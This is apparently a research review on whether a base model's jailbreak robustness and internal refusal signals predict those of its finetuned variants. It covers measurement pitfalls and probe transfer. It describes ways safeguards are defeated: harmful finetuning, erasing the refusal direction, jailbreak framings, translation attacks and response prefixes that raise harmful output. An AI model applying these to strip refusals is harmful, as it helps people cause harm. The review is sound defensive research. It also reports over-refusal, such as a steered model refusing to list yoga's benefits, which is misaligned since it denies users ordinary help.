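# Predicting the jailbreak robustness of finetuned open-weight models from their base models

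## Base models, finetuned variants and what is to be predicted

An open-weight language model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download and run it. Anyone can also finetune it, which means training it further on their own data, for example to teach it contract law, make it answer in Portuguese, or have it write code in a company's preferred style. Most released chat models have learned to refuse requests for help with crimes, weapons and similar harms. Finetuning tends to weaken these refusals, sometimes slightly and sometimes almost completely, and often unintentionally. If a measurement of the starting model could predict this damage, people could act on it before building or releasing a finetuned model. Whether such a measurement exists depends a good deal on what one wants to predict.

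### One model, from pretraining to a stranger's finetune

Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, is old, but its full history is easy to trace, and several later studies start from it.

Meta first pretrained a network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across about 1.8 trillion tokens of text, by the count in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The resulting model continues text, so when given a question it may answer or add more questions, since both happen in documents. A model at this stage, before any training to follow instructions or refuse requests, is called a *pretrained-only model*.

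Meta then turned the base model into an assistant and trained it to refuse harmful requests. *Llama 2* (2023) describes the safety part of this training. The model first learned to imitate examples of safe answers. Meta then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate model trained on people's preferences about safety scored the assistant's answers, and training pushed the assistant towards answers with high scores. Meta also generated answers with a line before the prompt telling the model to be safe and responsible, then finetuned the model on those answers without the line, so that it would stay cautious without the reminder. We call all of these steps *safety training* and the model Meta published afterwards a *released chat model*.

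In October 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*) finetuned this model as an ordinary customer might, with a single pass over Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, using the officially recommended settings. Before and after, they gave it 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. With Dolly, another everyday collection, it rose from 0.6% to 12.1%. Finetuning like this, on data with no harmful content, is called *benign finetuning*. *Harmful finetuning* is meant to remove refusals, and it needs very little data. After training on 100 harmful examples, the same model got the worst grade on 80.0% of the instructions.

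The benign result opened the field because it meant that a careful developer could ship an unsafe model without noticing. When Qi and colleagues kept the model and the Alpaca data but raised the learning rate or reduced the batch size, refusals generally declined more. These variants share a starting model, so no measurement of that model alone can explain why they differ. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found a cause that depends on both the starting model and the finetuning data: guardrails weakened more when the finetuning data resembled the data from the original safety training. Measurements of the starting model can therefore predict, at most, how robust its variants tend to be or how it will respond to a given kind of finetuning.

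From here on, the *base model* is the model a finetuning run starts from, whatever training it has already had, and the *finetuned variant* is the model that the run produces.

In their main experiments, Qi and colleagues used *full finetuning*, which updates every weight. Many developers instead use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which trains far fewer numbers. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a small addition, so that the model computes with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. A W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, and together they hold 65,536. LoRA files are also much smaller. On Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, Unsloth's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* has 8.03 billion weights at 16 bits each, or about 16 gigabytes. A LoRA addition for the same chat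 model, whiteDandelion's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-LoRA*, takes up 13.6 megabytes. Such a file is called an adapter, and it works only when applied to the original model.

### Activations, probes, refusal and jailbreaks

A language model passes a prompt through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token position. Llama-2-7b-Chat has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. As Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread*, the activations at one position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. The model can therefore combine information about a whole request only at the end of the prompt, and researchers often examine the activations there.

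Suppose researchers take a few hundred prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless, such as "How do I sharpen a kitchen knife?", and for each one record the 4,096 activations at the last position in layer 15. They then fit a linear *probe*, a weighted sum of these activations that is positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the rest. If the probe also separates prompts it wasn't fitted on, the activations contain information about whether a prompt is harmful. This doesn't show that the model uses that information when it answers.

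Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found something in the activations that chat models do use. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions, did the same for 128 harmless ones, and subtracted:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They computed an r for every layer and for several positions at the end of the prompt, and kept the one with the strongest effect on refusal, the *refusal direction*. In 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights, erasing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

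A *jailbreak* gets past a model's refusals through the prompt alone. A chat model that declines to write a phishing e-mail may write one when the user asks for it as a prop in a stage play. Other jailbreaks add a string of near-gibberish that a search program has tuned against a particular model. The usual measure is the *attack success rate* (ASR). Researchers send the model a set of harmful prompts, disguised or plain, and a judge, normally another language model, marks whether each response complies. The ASR is the fraction of responses that do. This measure is crude because a useless harmful answer can count as much as a useful one, but most of the evidence comes in this form.

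### Two things that papers call a base model

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) defines a base model as the last checkpoint of a pretraining run. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch et al., 2025) uses the term the same way. Its Olmo 3 Base has gone through pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and two shorter stages of the same general kind, but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

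*One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses "pretrained" for a publicly released model that already has its safety training, because someone else will finetune it. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a table of fourteen checkpoints labels the chat model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct "Base" and the pretrained-only model "upstream". Usage on Hugging Face tends to be similar. The "base_model" field described in its *Model Cards* documentation can hold any model from which someone made a finetune, an adapter or a merge, and the example there, zephyr-7b-beta, is a chat model. The loading code in doupari's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-question* likewise assigns Meta's released chat model to a variable named base_model before adding the adapter.

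A lot of training separates a pretrained-only model from its post-trained version. For Olmo 3, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) lists 2.1 million example conversations, 10,957 of them from the safety dataset CoCoNot, and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The checkpoint table in Ai2's *Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO* shows that the developers released the model after each stage, so a finetuner can start from any of these checkpoints. Even the pretraining data included some instructions and worked reasoning, which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately added in a late stage of training Olmo 3 Base to prepare it for post-training.

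What to predict depends on whether the variant was finetuned from a released chat model or a pretrained-only model. A released chat model already refuses some requests, so the question is how many of those refusals survive finetuning. A pretrained-only model has no refusals to preserve. If its variant reliably refuses anything, it probably learned to do so from the finetuning data, and the useful question is whether pretraining affects how well it learns this. The tests also differ. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) gives pretrained-only models the opening of a harmful text and checks whether they complete it, and keeps the standard benchmarks of harmful requests for models that can follow instructions.

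*Decomposed Trust* (2025) compares chat and pretrained-only Llama-2 models. Under jailbreak-style instructions, the chat models made more errors of moral judgement. Finetuning the pretrained-only 7B model on mathematics raised its error rate from 10.20% to 91.80%. These figures do not rank the models by ASR, because a model that misjudges an action will not necessarily help someone carry it out. They are still a good reason to check whether a result from one kind of base model holds for the other.

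### Three predictions

People who ask whether a base model predicts its finetuned variants may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often taken as evidence for another.

They may mean *prompt transfer*, which is whether a particular prompt that breaks the base model will also break the variant. Tan and colleagues study an attacker who wants to predict this. The attacker can inspect the base model, a released chat model, as closely as they like and knows that a company has finetuned it, but cannot query the company's variant and has not seen its training data.

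The prediction may instead be about *inherited robustness*, which means that if one base model resists jailbreaks better than another, its variants will also resist them better after the same finetuning. This is a claim about rates and rankings, and a study with a single base model cannot test it.

Prompt transfer can be perfect even when robustness is not inherited. Suppose model A complies with 10 of 100 jailbreaks and model B with 20. After the same finetuning, A's variant complies with the original 10 and 40 others, and B's variant with the original 20 and 5 others. All the original jailbreaks still work, but A's variant is now less safe than B's because it complies with 50 jailbreaks rather than 25.

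Chang and colleagues took pretrained-only models from 25 data recipes, with three pretraining runs per recipe, and gave each the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples. This produced 150 models of one billion weights each. They measured how often each model failed to refuse each of some 3,200 jailbreak prompts. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 after correction for sampling noise. The correlation was 0.811 for models that shared only the data recipe and 0.779 for models that shared neither. Which prompts work therefore depends mostly on the individual pretraining run and very little on the data recipe.

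The overall jailbreak success rate followed a different pattern. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run within a recipe for 32%, and the order of the safety-training examples for 19%. The intervals are wide (12% to 70% for the data recipe), so the exact split is unreliable. Still, reordering the examples changed the overall rate, even though it barely changed the list of weak spots. These models all went straight from pretraining to one safety recipe, and none were finetuned again for a specific task. The experiment therefore shows that predicting the overall rate is a different problem from predicting the weak spots, but it doesn't settle either problem for the variants that developers build from chat models.

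The remaining prediction is *feature survival*, meaning whether the internal signs of safety, such as a probe's reading of harmfulness or the refusal direction, are still there after finetuning. Laubrock's results are a reason for caution about using this as a stand-in for robustness, although they concern judgements other than harm. He compared six pretrained-only models with their post-trained versions on whether statements, some of them negated, were true. Probes identified which statements were true with accuracy at or near the ceiling in every model, but several of the pretrained-only models answered poorly. Further training repaired the answers by changing how the models used information they already had. Finetuning could plausibly do the reverse to refusals, leaving a variant that complies with a request even though its activations still mark it as harmful. Researchers can read harmfulness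 even from pretrained-only models, which have had no safety training.

### Who needs an answer

A developer choosing between two base models needs to know how much of each model's robustness a finetuned version would inherit. Many such developers are small, and *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) points out that small open models attract them because finetuning is fairly easy on consumer hardware. Qi and colleagues imagine a developer who builds a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the safety training that came with the model, and takes no further precautions. If the base model's published robustness score predicted the robustness of the finished chatbot, this developer could easily choose between models by comparing scores. A score that didn't predict it would do harm by encouraging the developer to rely on the original safety training.

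Prompt transfer is the pressing problem for organisations that release weights, because they cannot withdraw a model once it is released. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI models. OpenAI reverted an April 2025 update of GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, however, is downloaded more than 3 million times a month, and nobody can recall or patch the copies. A jailbreak that works on such a model and most of its descendants stays useful to attackers for as long as people run any of them.

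The number of finetuned variants makes it hard for evaluators to test each one. Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family in August 2026, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Alibaba claims more than 300,000, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. Some of these are only compressed copies, but adapters and finetunes make up 123,228 of the 134,553 Qwen derivatives in an undated table on the site, *hf derivatives monthly*. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's estimate that 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared every day in the first seven months of 2026. Running the 330 instructions of Qi and colleagues on each would mean grading some 60,000 to 70,000 responses a day for this family alone, without testing any disguised prompts. Variants are also increasingly built on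 other variants. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two derivations away from the original. The base model for each of these is itself a variant, quite possibly one that no evaluator has tested.

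## Measuring robustness and testing a prediction

To test a prediction about a finetuned variant, researchers must measure its robustness, and most report an attack success rate (ASR). The ASR depends on which harmful prompts they send, how they sample the responses, which judge they use, and where they set the threshold between failure and success. Any of the first three choices can change the result by tens of percentage points.

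### How an ASR is produced

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on medical data and tested it on several public sets of harmful requests. The finetuned model refused 79.5% of the HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of the AdvBench requests. Each set came with its own judge, so differences between the prompts may not explain the whole gap. Some sets also contain requests that no model needs to refuse. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, read 160 supposedly prohibited prompts from an earlier comparison of jailbreaks and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it worsens a model's ASR but doesn't make the model less safe.

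The next choice is how to sample. A language model normally picks each token at random from a list of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four chat models on 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five random seeds for each. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests got different verdicts across the 20 responses. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response agreed with the verdict from many samples 92.5% of the time. These differences partly cancel out in an overall ASR, but they are a bigger problem in studies of prompt transfer, which test whether one specific prompt still works.

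Researchers can also take several responses to each request and count the request as a success if any of them succeeds. If each response has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, then 90 tries have about a 60% chance of at least one success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama-2-7b-Chat. With one response per request, none succeeded according to their strictest judge, but with 100 responses per request, half of the requests succeeded at least once. Attack success rates (ASRs) from different numbers of tries are therefore not comparable, but published work has compared them. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published result in which one attack had an ASR of 89% and another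 had 31%, but the first was given 392 tries per request and the second only one.

Measured robustness also depends on the attack's settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an attack's most successful configuration still failed on some prompts where other configurations succeeded.

### Why judges disagree

The crudest judge is a keyword list, which counts a response as a success if it contains no phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". Researchers still use keyword lists for finetuned models, for instance in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which also reports a score from a judge model. The usual alternative is to have a large language model (LLM) judge the response.

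The StrongREJECT score, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measures how much the response would help. An LLM marks whether the model refused (1 or 0), then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0, as does an answer that complies but has no useful content. Researchers who need a binary result often count any score above 0.5 as a success. An answer rated 3 and 3 scores exactly 0.5, so it doesn't count as a success, but an answer rated 3 and 4 does because it scores 0.625.

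These judges can disagree almost completely. Nguyen and colleagues tested a jailbreak that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and translates the responses back. Across three models, its ASR was 96.0% by keywords, 62.7% by a finetuned classifier, and 2.7% by an LLM following the StrongREJECT criteria. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 final responses only translated the request back into English. A translation contains no apology, so the keyword list counted it as a success. No fixed correction would reconcile the judges, because which one gives the higher score depends on the jailbreak. A jailbreak based on science-fiction stories scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT criteria.

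Keyword lists are even riskier for judging finetuned models. A finetuned model may learn to refuse in different words or start to ramble, and a keyword judge would count either change as a loss of safety.

LLM judges mostly avoid that mistake, but they make others. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-weight models with five common methods, had people label 6,642 of the responses, and compared the labels with the verdicts of four established judges. In the main test, which used a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges' average accuracy was only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. HarmBench's judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to undisguised requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Combining the judges' verdicts didn't help, because the judges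 tended to make the same mistakes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

Judges may still be useful on ordinary responses. People labelled only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already scored above 0.5. This excluded plain refusals, which judges usually get right, and any harmful responses that the StrongREJECT judge had missed. The labellers also counted an attempt to comply as harmful even if the content was wrong, which StrongREJECT is not designed to measure. Souly and colleagues had people rate a broader mix of 1,361 responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, their own judge overrated jailbreaks by only 0.012 on average, compared with 0.484 for keyword matching. An LLM judge can probably tell a variant that refuses nearly everything from one that complies with nearly everything. It is much less reliable for ranking two variants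 that both give evasive or half-useful answers.

Judge errors are worst for comparisons when they differ from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true ASR of 50%, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports an ASR of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second. The reason is that

measured ASR = (detection rate × true ASR) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − true ASR))

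and the two rates can differ even when overall accuracy is the same. The numbers fit if the judge detects 76% of real successes and raises false alarms on 16% of failures for the first model, against 90% and 30% for the second.

Anyone who knows these rates can solve the equation for the true ASR, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out a correction of this kind. But the rates must come from the model whose ASR is being corrected. Applying the first model's rates to the second gives a "corrected" ASR of 73%, which is further from the true value than the raw 60%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem with real exam answers, where using one set of error rates for two models identified the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. A variant often writes differently from its base model, so a study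 that compares their ASRs should have people label some responses from each.

### How much identical finetuning runs differ

Repeating a finetuning run can give a noticeably different result, even with the prompts and the judge fixed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They finetuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 with LoRA on Dolly and, separately, on Alpaca, using 14,624 examples from each dataset and leaving out safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds for five epochs, or passes over the data, and saved a checkpoint after every epoch, which gave 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from finetuning the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

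A judge model then counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled. Finetuning made the models substantially more compliant in all four combinations of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied. After four epochs on Dolly, Llama variants that differed only in their seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests at temperature 0.7. Scores also varied when the same checkpoint was given the same requests five times, generally more for the finetuned models than for the base models.

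Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased average compliance for the Llama variants, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with a single variant might have concluded the opposite. For Mistral, temperature made no clear difference. Extra epochs either raised compliance further or left it at its new level. Training the Llama model on its own answers did far less harm, and after one epoch on its own answers to the Dolly questions it was safer than before. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from the new content of the data rather than the mechanics of LoRA training.

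Fraser and colleagues describe their starting models as instruction-tuned, but their links lead to the pretrained-only versions. If they used those, part of the rise in compliance may come from the models learning to answer questions at all. Whichever versions they used, the variation between seeds limits how accurate any prediction from the base model can be, and estimating that limit requires more than one run per setting.

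### What chance alone can do

Suppose a variant complies with 20 of 100 prompts. The standard error of its ASR is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100) = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 8 points, on either side of 20%, so the true rate could plausibly be 13% or 27%.

Comparing two variants combines the uncertainty in both measurements. If both have a true rate of 20%, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 0.04, or 5.7 points. The measured rates of two equally robust variants will then differ by 10 points or more in roughly one comparison in twelve. Using the same prompts for both usually reduces the standard error, because variants tend to resist the same prompts. Four times as many prompts would halve the interval, provided that the prompts are really different. Souly and colleagues found, for example, that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench ask for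 bomb-making instructions.

The simple formula fails for very safe models. If a base model complies with none of 100 prompts, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the model were certain never to comply. The Wilson interval, which Larsen uses for his percentages, runs from 0 to 3.7% in this case.

### What counts as a prediction

A prediction is useful only if researchers make it before they test the variant, check it on base models they didn't use to develop it, and show that it is more accurate than simple alternatives. These requirements matter because, once the results are in, it is fairly easy to find some property of base models that correlates with the robustness of their variants.

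In *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) did all of this for a different problem, predicting how further training changes a model's abilities in areas such as mathematics and code. They put each model through four short, standard training runs and used the effects to predict how it would respond to other training. After developing the method on three model families, they fixed their predictions for a new model, GLM-4-9B, before looking at its results. The predictions did well overall, but one version of the method got the direction of change in science wrong. If they had seen the GLM results earlier, they could have adjusted the method to fit them and not discovered this failure. They revised the procedure, froze it again, and tested it on Granite-3.1-8B, where its typical error was 0.55, compared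 with 1.17 for a competing method that used only the model's current abilities.

The safest test of a predictor holds out whole model families. Testing on new variants of familiar base models is too easy, because a predictor trained on several Llama variants can do well on the next one just by identifying it as a Llama. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes an attempt to predict which of two attack routes would work better against a model. Results from the same model family helped, but for a family that was not in the predictor's training data, its choices were worse than the baseline.

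The obvious baselines for comparison are the base model's own ASR and the average ASR of earlier variants from its family. If the variant is already available, running a few test queries on it is another. Elaborate methods can be less accurate than simple ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) fitted methods for estimating benchmark scores on weaker models and tested them on the strongest. All but one did worse than a plain average over a random sample of questions.

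How hard the base model's own score is to beat depends on the finetuning. Seth and colleagues finetuned four chat models on mathematics and on code, and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks:

| Base model | Before finetuning | After mathematics | After code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | 77.5% | 51.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | 72.5% | 13.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 70.1% | 47.2% |
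| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | 60.9% | 65.2% |

After finetuning on mathematics, the models keep their original order by refusal rate, so a probe that predicted this order would have added nothing to the simple baseline of assuming that the order stays the same. After finetuning on code, the model that originally refused least refuses most. Four models with one run per cell are too few to establish a general pattern, but the results show why a study should report this baseline for every kind of finetuning it covers.

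Four base models are also far too few for a correlation. With n base models, a correlation between the prediction and the outcome is significant at the 5% level only if it exceeds

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

where t is the usual cut-off for n − 2 degrees of freedom. For eight base models t is 2.45, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.71. For four it has to exceed 0.95, and for twenty, 0.44. Sending each model 10,000 prompts instead of 100 would make the eight ASRs much more precise, but there would still be eight points on the graph. Ten variants of each base model don't make 80 independent points either, because variants of the same model share whatever made it robust or fragile.

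Small studies can miss a real correlation or report a false one. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would be useful to know, a study of eight base models would find a significant result only about a quarter of the time, and any significant result would overstate the correlation. Larger comparisons reduce this problem, such as TamperBench, which puts many open-weight models through the same finetuning attacks. A researcher who tries ten independent measurements with no predictive value has a 40% chance of finding at least one that is significant at the 5% level. A significant correlation is therefore much stronger evidence if the researcher named the measurement in advance.

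## What probes read in base models and in their variants

A measurement of a base model can predict the robustness of its variants only if it captures something that finetuning preserves. Internal representations of harm and refusal are an obvious candidate. Models already have them before refusal training, and a probe fitted to a pretrained model usually still works on the models trained from it. It is much less clear that these representations determine whether a variant refuses.

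### Harm and refusal before safety training

An example with two numbers per activation, instead of 4,096, shows how researchers use a refusal direction, the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose the harmful prompts average (5, 2) and the harmless ones (1, 2). The difference is r = (4, 0), so on average only the first number distinguishes the two groups. To erase the direction, researchers scale r to length 1, which gives r̂ = (1, 0), and subtract whatever part of an activation x lies along it:

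x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

Erasing the direction changes an activation of (6, 3) to (0, 3). Adding the direction means adding r, which moves a harmless prompt's activation from (1, 3) to (5, 3), about where a harmful prompt's would be. Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and position but added it only at the layer it came from.

Arditi and colleagues also tested whether safety training creates these directions. In an appendix, they looked for the refusal directions of four chat models in the corresponding pretrained-only models. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through both models in each pair and computed the cosine similarity between the chat model's direction and each prompt's activation at the last position. Cosine similarity is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. In the pretrained-only models, it was high for harmful instructions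 and low for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. They concluded that the direction already exists after pretraining and that safety training repurposes it. In *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment*, Kazemi, Chegini and Safi (2026) found that individual neurons that control refusal in Qwen3 chat models already largely separate harmful from harmless prompts in the pretrained-only versions.

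Whether pretrained-only models refuse harmful requests depends on how the prompt is formatted. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) laid the request out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. Their pretrained-only models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, compared with 90% and 3% for the chat models. A refusal is a fairly likely continuation of a harmful request to an assistant. Arditi and colleagues write that pretrained-only models do not refuse harmful requests, but they gave these models a bare instruction followed by a line break, which could be the start of almost any document.

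One explanation is that these models were trained on other chatbots' refusals, since web text collected since late 2022 contains a lot of ChatGPT output. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, Kissane and colleagues found that chat training strengthened a refusal mechanism that was already there. LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predate ChatGPT, did not fit this pattern. But chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. In a comment under the post, a co-author reported that Pythia 12B, whose training data (the Pile) date from 2020, refused 13% of harmful requests, although it also often produced nonsense. When the prompt began with a description of a helpful, polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, but many of the refusals were incompetent.

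In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) showed how easily these refusals change. They tested the 7B version of Olmo 3 Base, whose training data are public, on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones with similar wording. They fixed the first few tokens of the response, let the model write the rest, and had a judge model grade the result.

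With no fixed opening, the model refused 56% of the unsafe prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. Starting the response with "I'm sorry" raised refusals to about 99% of the unsafe prompts, but also to 89% of the safe ones. An opening that signalled agreement cut refusals of unsafe prompts to about 18%. The word "Okay" had opposite effects depending on the punctuation and spacing before it. After a full stop and a blank line, it raised refusals to 82%, and only 0.2% of the responses to unsafe prompts were harmful. After a single space, it lowered refusals to 38%, and 42% of the responses were harmful.

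Wang and colleagues traced these effects to the training data. The data from pretraining and from the later stage both contain documents with paragraphs that begin "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When a response began with "I'm sorry", the model's activations moved closer to those it produced on such documents. Both versions of "Okay" moved the activations towards those for worked reasoning, although the effect faded much faster for the version after a space. No one could have predicted from this resemblance alone which version led to harmful answers. Among the models they tested, "Okay" after a blank line helped only in Olmo. In the pretrained-only Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, it made refusals of unsafe prompts less common.

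A pretrained-only model therefore has no single refusal rate that could serve as a predictor. This one refused between 18% and 99% of the same 200 prompts. Its activations while it reads the prompt may be a steadier measure.

### Reusing a probe after further training

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) is the most direct test of whether such a measurement still works after finetuning. Tsatsos trained a probe on each of four pretrained-only models to distinguish unsafe from safe prompts, then applied it unchanged to two of that model's successors. One was the developer's own chat model. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means finetuning on some 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1.

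The prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts are harder than usual to tell apart because they use the same alarming words. For example, the safe prompt "How can I kill a Python process?" has the unsafe counterpart "How can I kill a person?" Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type, trained each probe on seven groups, and tested it on the eighth. He chose the layer using only the training groups, and averaged the activations over the last eight tokens of each prompt.

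Tsatsos scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a random safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. He also measured the angle between each successor's safety direction and the base model's. He calculated the safety direction the same way as a refusal direction, but without choosing the layer and position that most affect refusal.

| Base model | AUC on base model | AUC on distilled model | Angle | AUC on chat model | Angle |
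|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 34.9° | 0.872 | 33.6° |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 35.1° | 0.925 | 24.2° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 31.2° | 0.926 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 30.5° | 0.938 | 17.1° |

The probes worked about as well on the successors as on the base models. New probes trained on each successor did little better, with AUCs at most 0.033 higher. These results don't rule out a small loss. The 95% intervals for the distilled versions of the two smallest models extend to losses of 0.045 and 0.034, and the true uncertainty is larger because the eight rounds of testing shared most of their training prompts.

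A probe's AUC is bound to stay about the same if the model has barely changed, so in a preliminary run Tsatsos compared each successor's activations with the base model's on the same prompts. The average cosine similarity was between 0.79 and 0.96 for the distilled models. It was at least 0.9998 for models trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone, so he left those out.

These probes work about equally well on all four base models, with AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931. A measurement that varies so little between base models can't explain why some of them produce more robust variants than others, so the probes are little help in choosing one.

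### Why a large rotation does little damage

Two directions 35° apart in a 4,096-dimensional space are closely related, even though 35° would be a big change in two dimensions. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.82. For two directions chosen at random, the cosine has a standard deviation of only 1/√4096, or about 0.016, so they are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular.

The effect on a probe follows from a simple model. A probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's own direction. Suppose the scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width, with their centres d standard deviations apart. If the noise is equally large in every direction, rotating the difference between the two groups by an angle θ leaves the width of the curves unchanged and reduces the distance between them to

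d′ = d × cos θ

The AUC depends only on this distance:

AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The √2 appears because the AUC compares two random scores, and the difference between them varies more than either score alone.

A probe with a separation of 3 standard deviations has an AUC of about 0.98. After a rotation of 35°, the separation is 3 × 0.82 = 2.46, and the AUC is still 0.96. Even a rotation of 60°, which halves the separation, leaves an AUC of 0.86. The probe becomes useless only as the angle approaches 90°.

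The base models' probes did slightly better than the formula predicted. A new probe trained on the distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an AUC of 0.881. For a rotation of 34.9°, the formula predicted that the base model's probe would reach about 0.83, but that probe reached 0.875. Across the four distilled models, the base models' probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a new probe achieved, whereas the formula predicted 82% to 86%. A likely reason is that part of each rotation was perpendicular to the probe's direction, where it can't affect the score. But this rests on four models with wide intervals, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern, so Tsatsos treats it as exploratory.

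He also checked whether the rotation was specific to safety. He built 38 control directions in the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than average. Distillation rotated these by similar amounts, and the prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family. A rotation of 30° to 35° is therefore ordinary for this kind of training and does not by itself show that safety has suffered. The angle also did not indicate how well a probe would transfer. The largest rotations came with AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.010, and the smallest with gains of 0.006 and 0.027.

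### Prompts that only sound harmful

A probe that scores well may be reading something other than harm. In many prompt sets, the harmful and harmless prompts use such different words that a program can tell them apart by counting words. According to Tsatsos, an earlier paper, *False Sense of Security* (2026), found that probes for malicious requests relied on trigger words and typical phrasing. In that paper, word counts performed as well as the probes, and both failed on new kinds of prompts.

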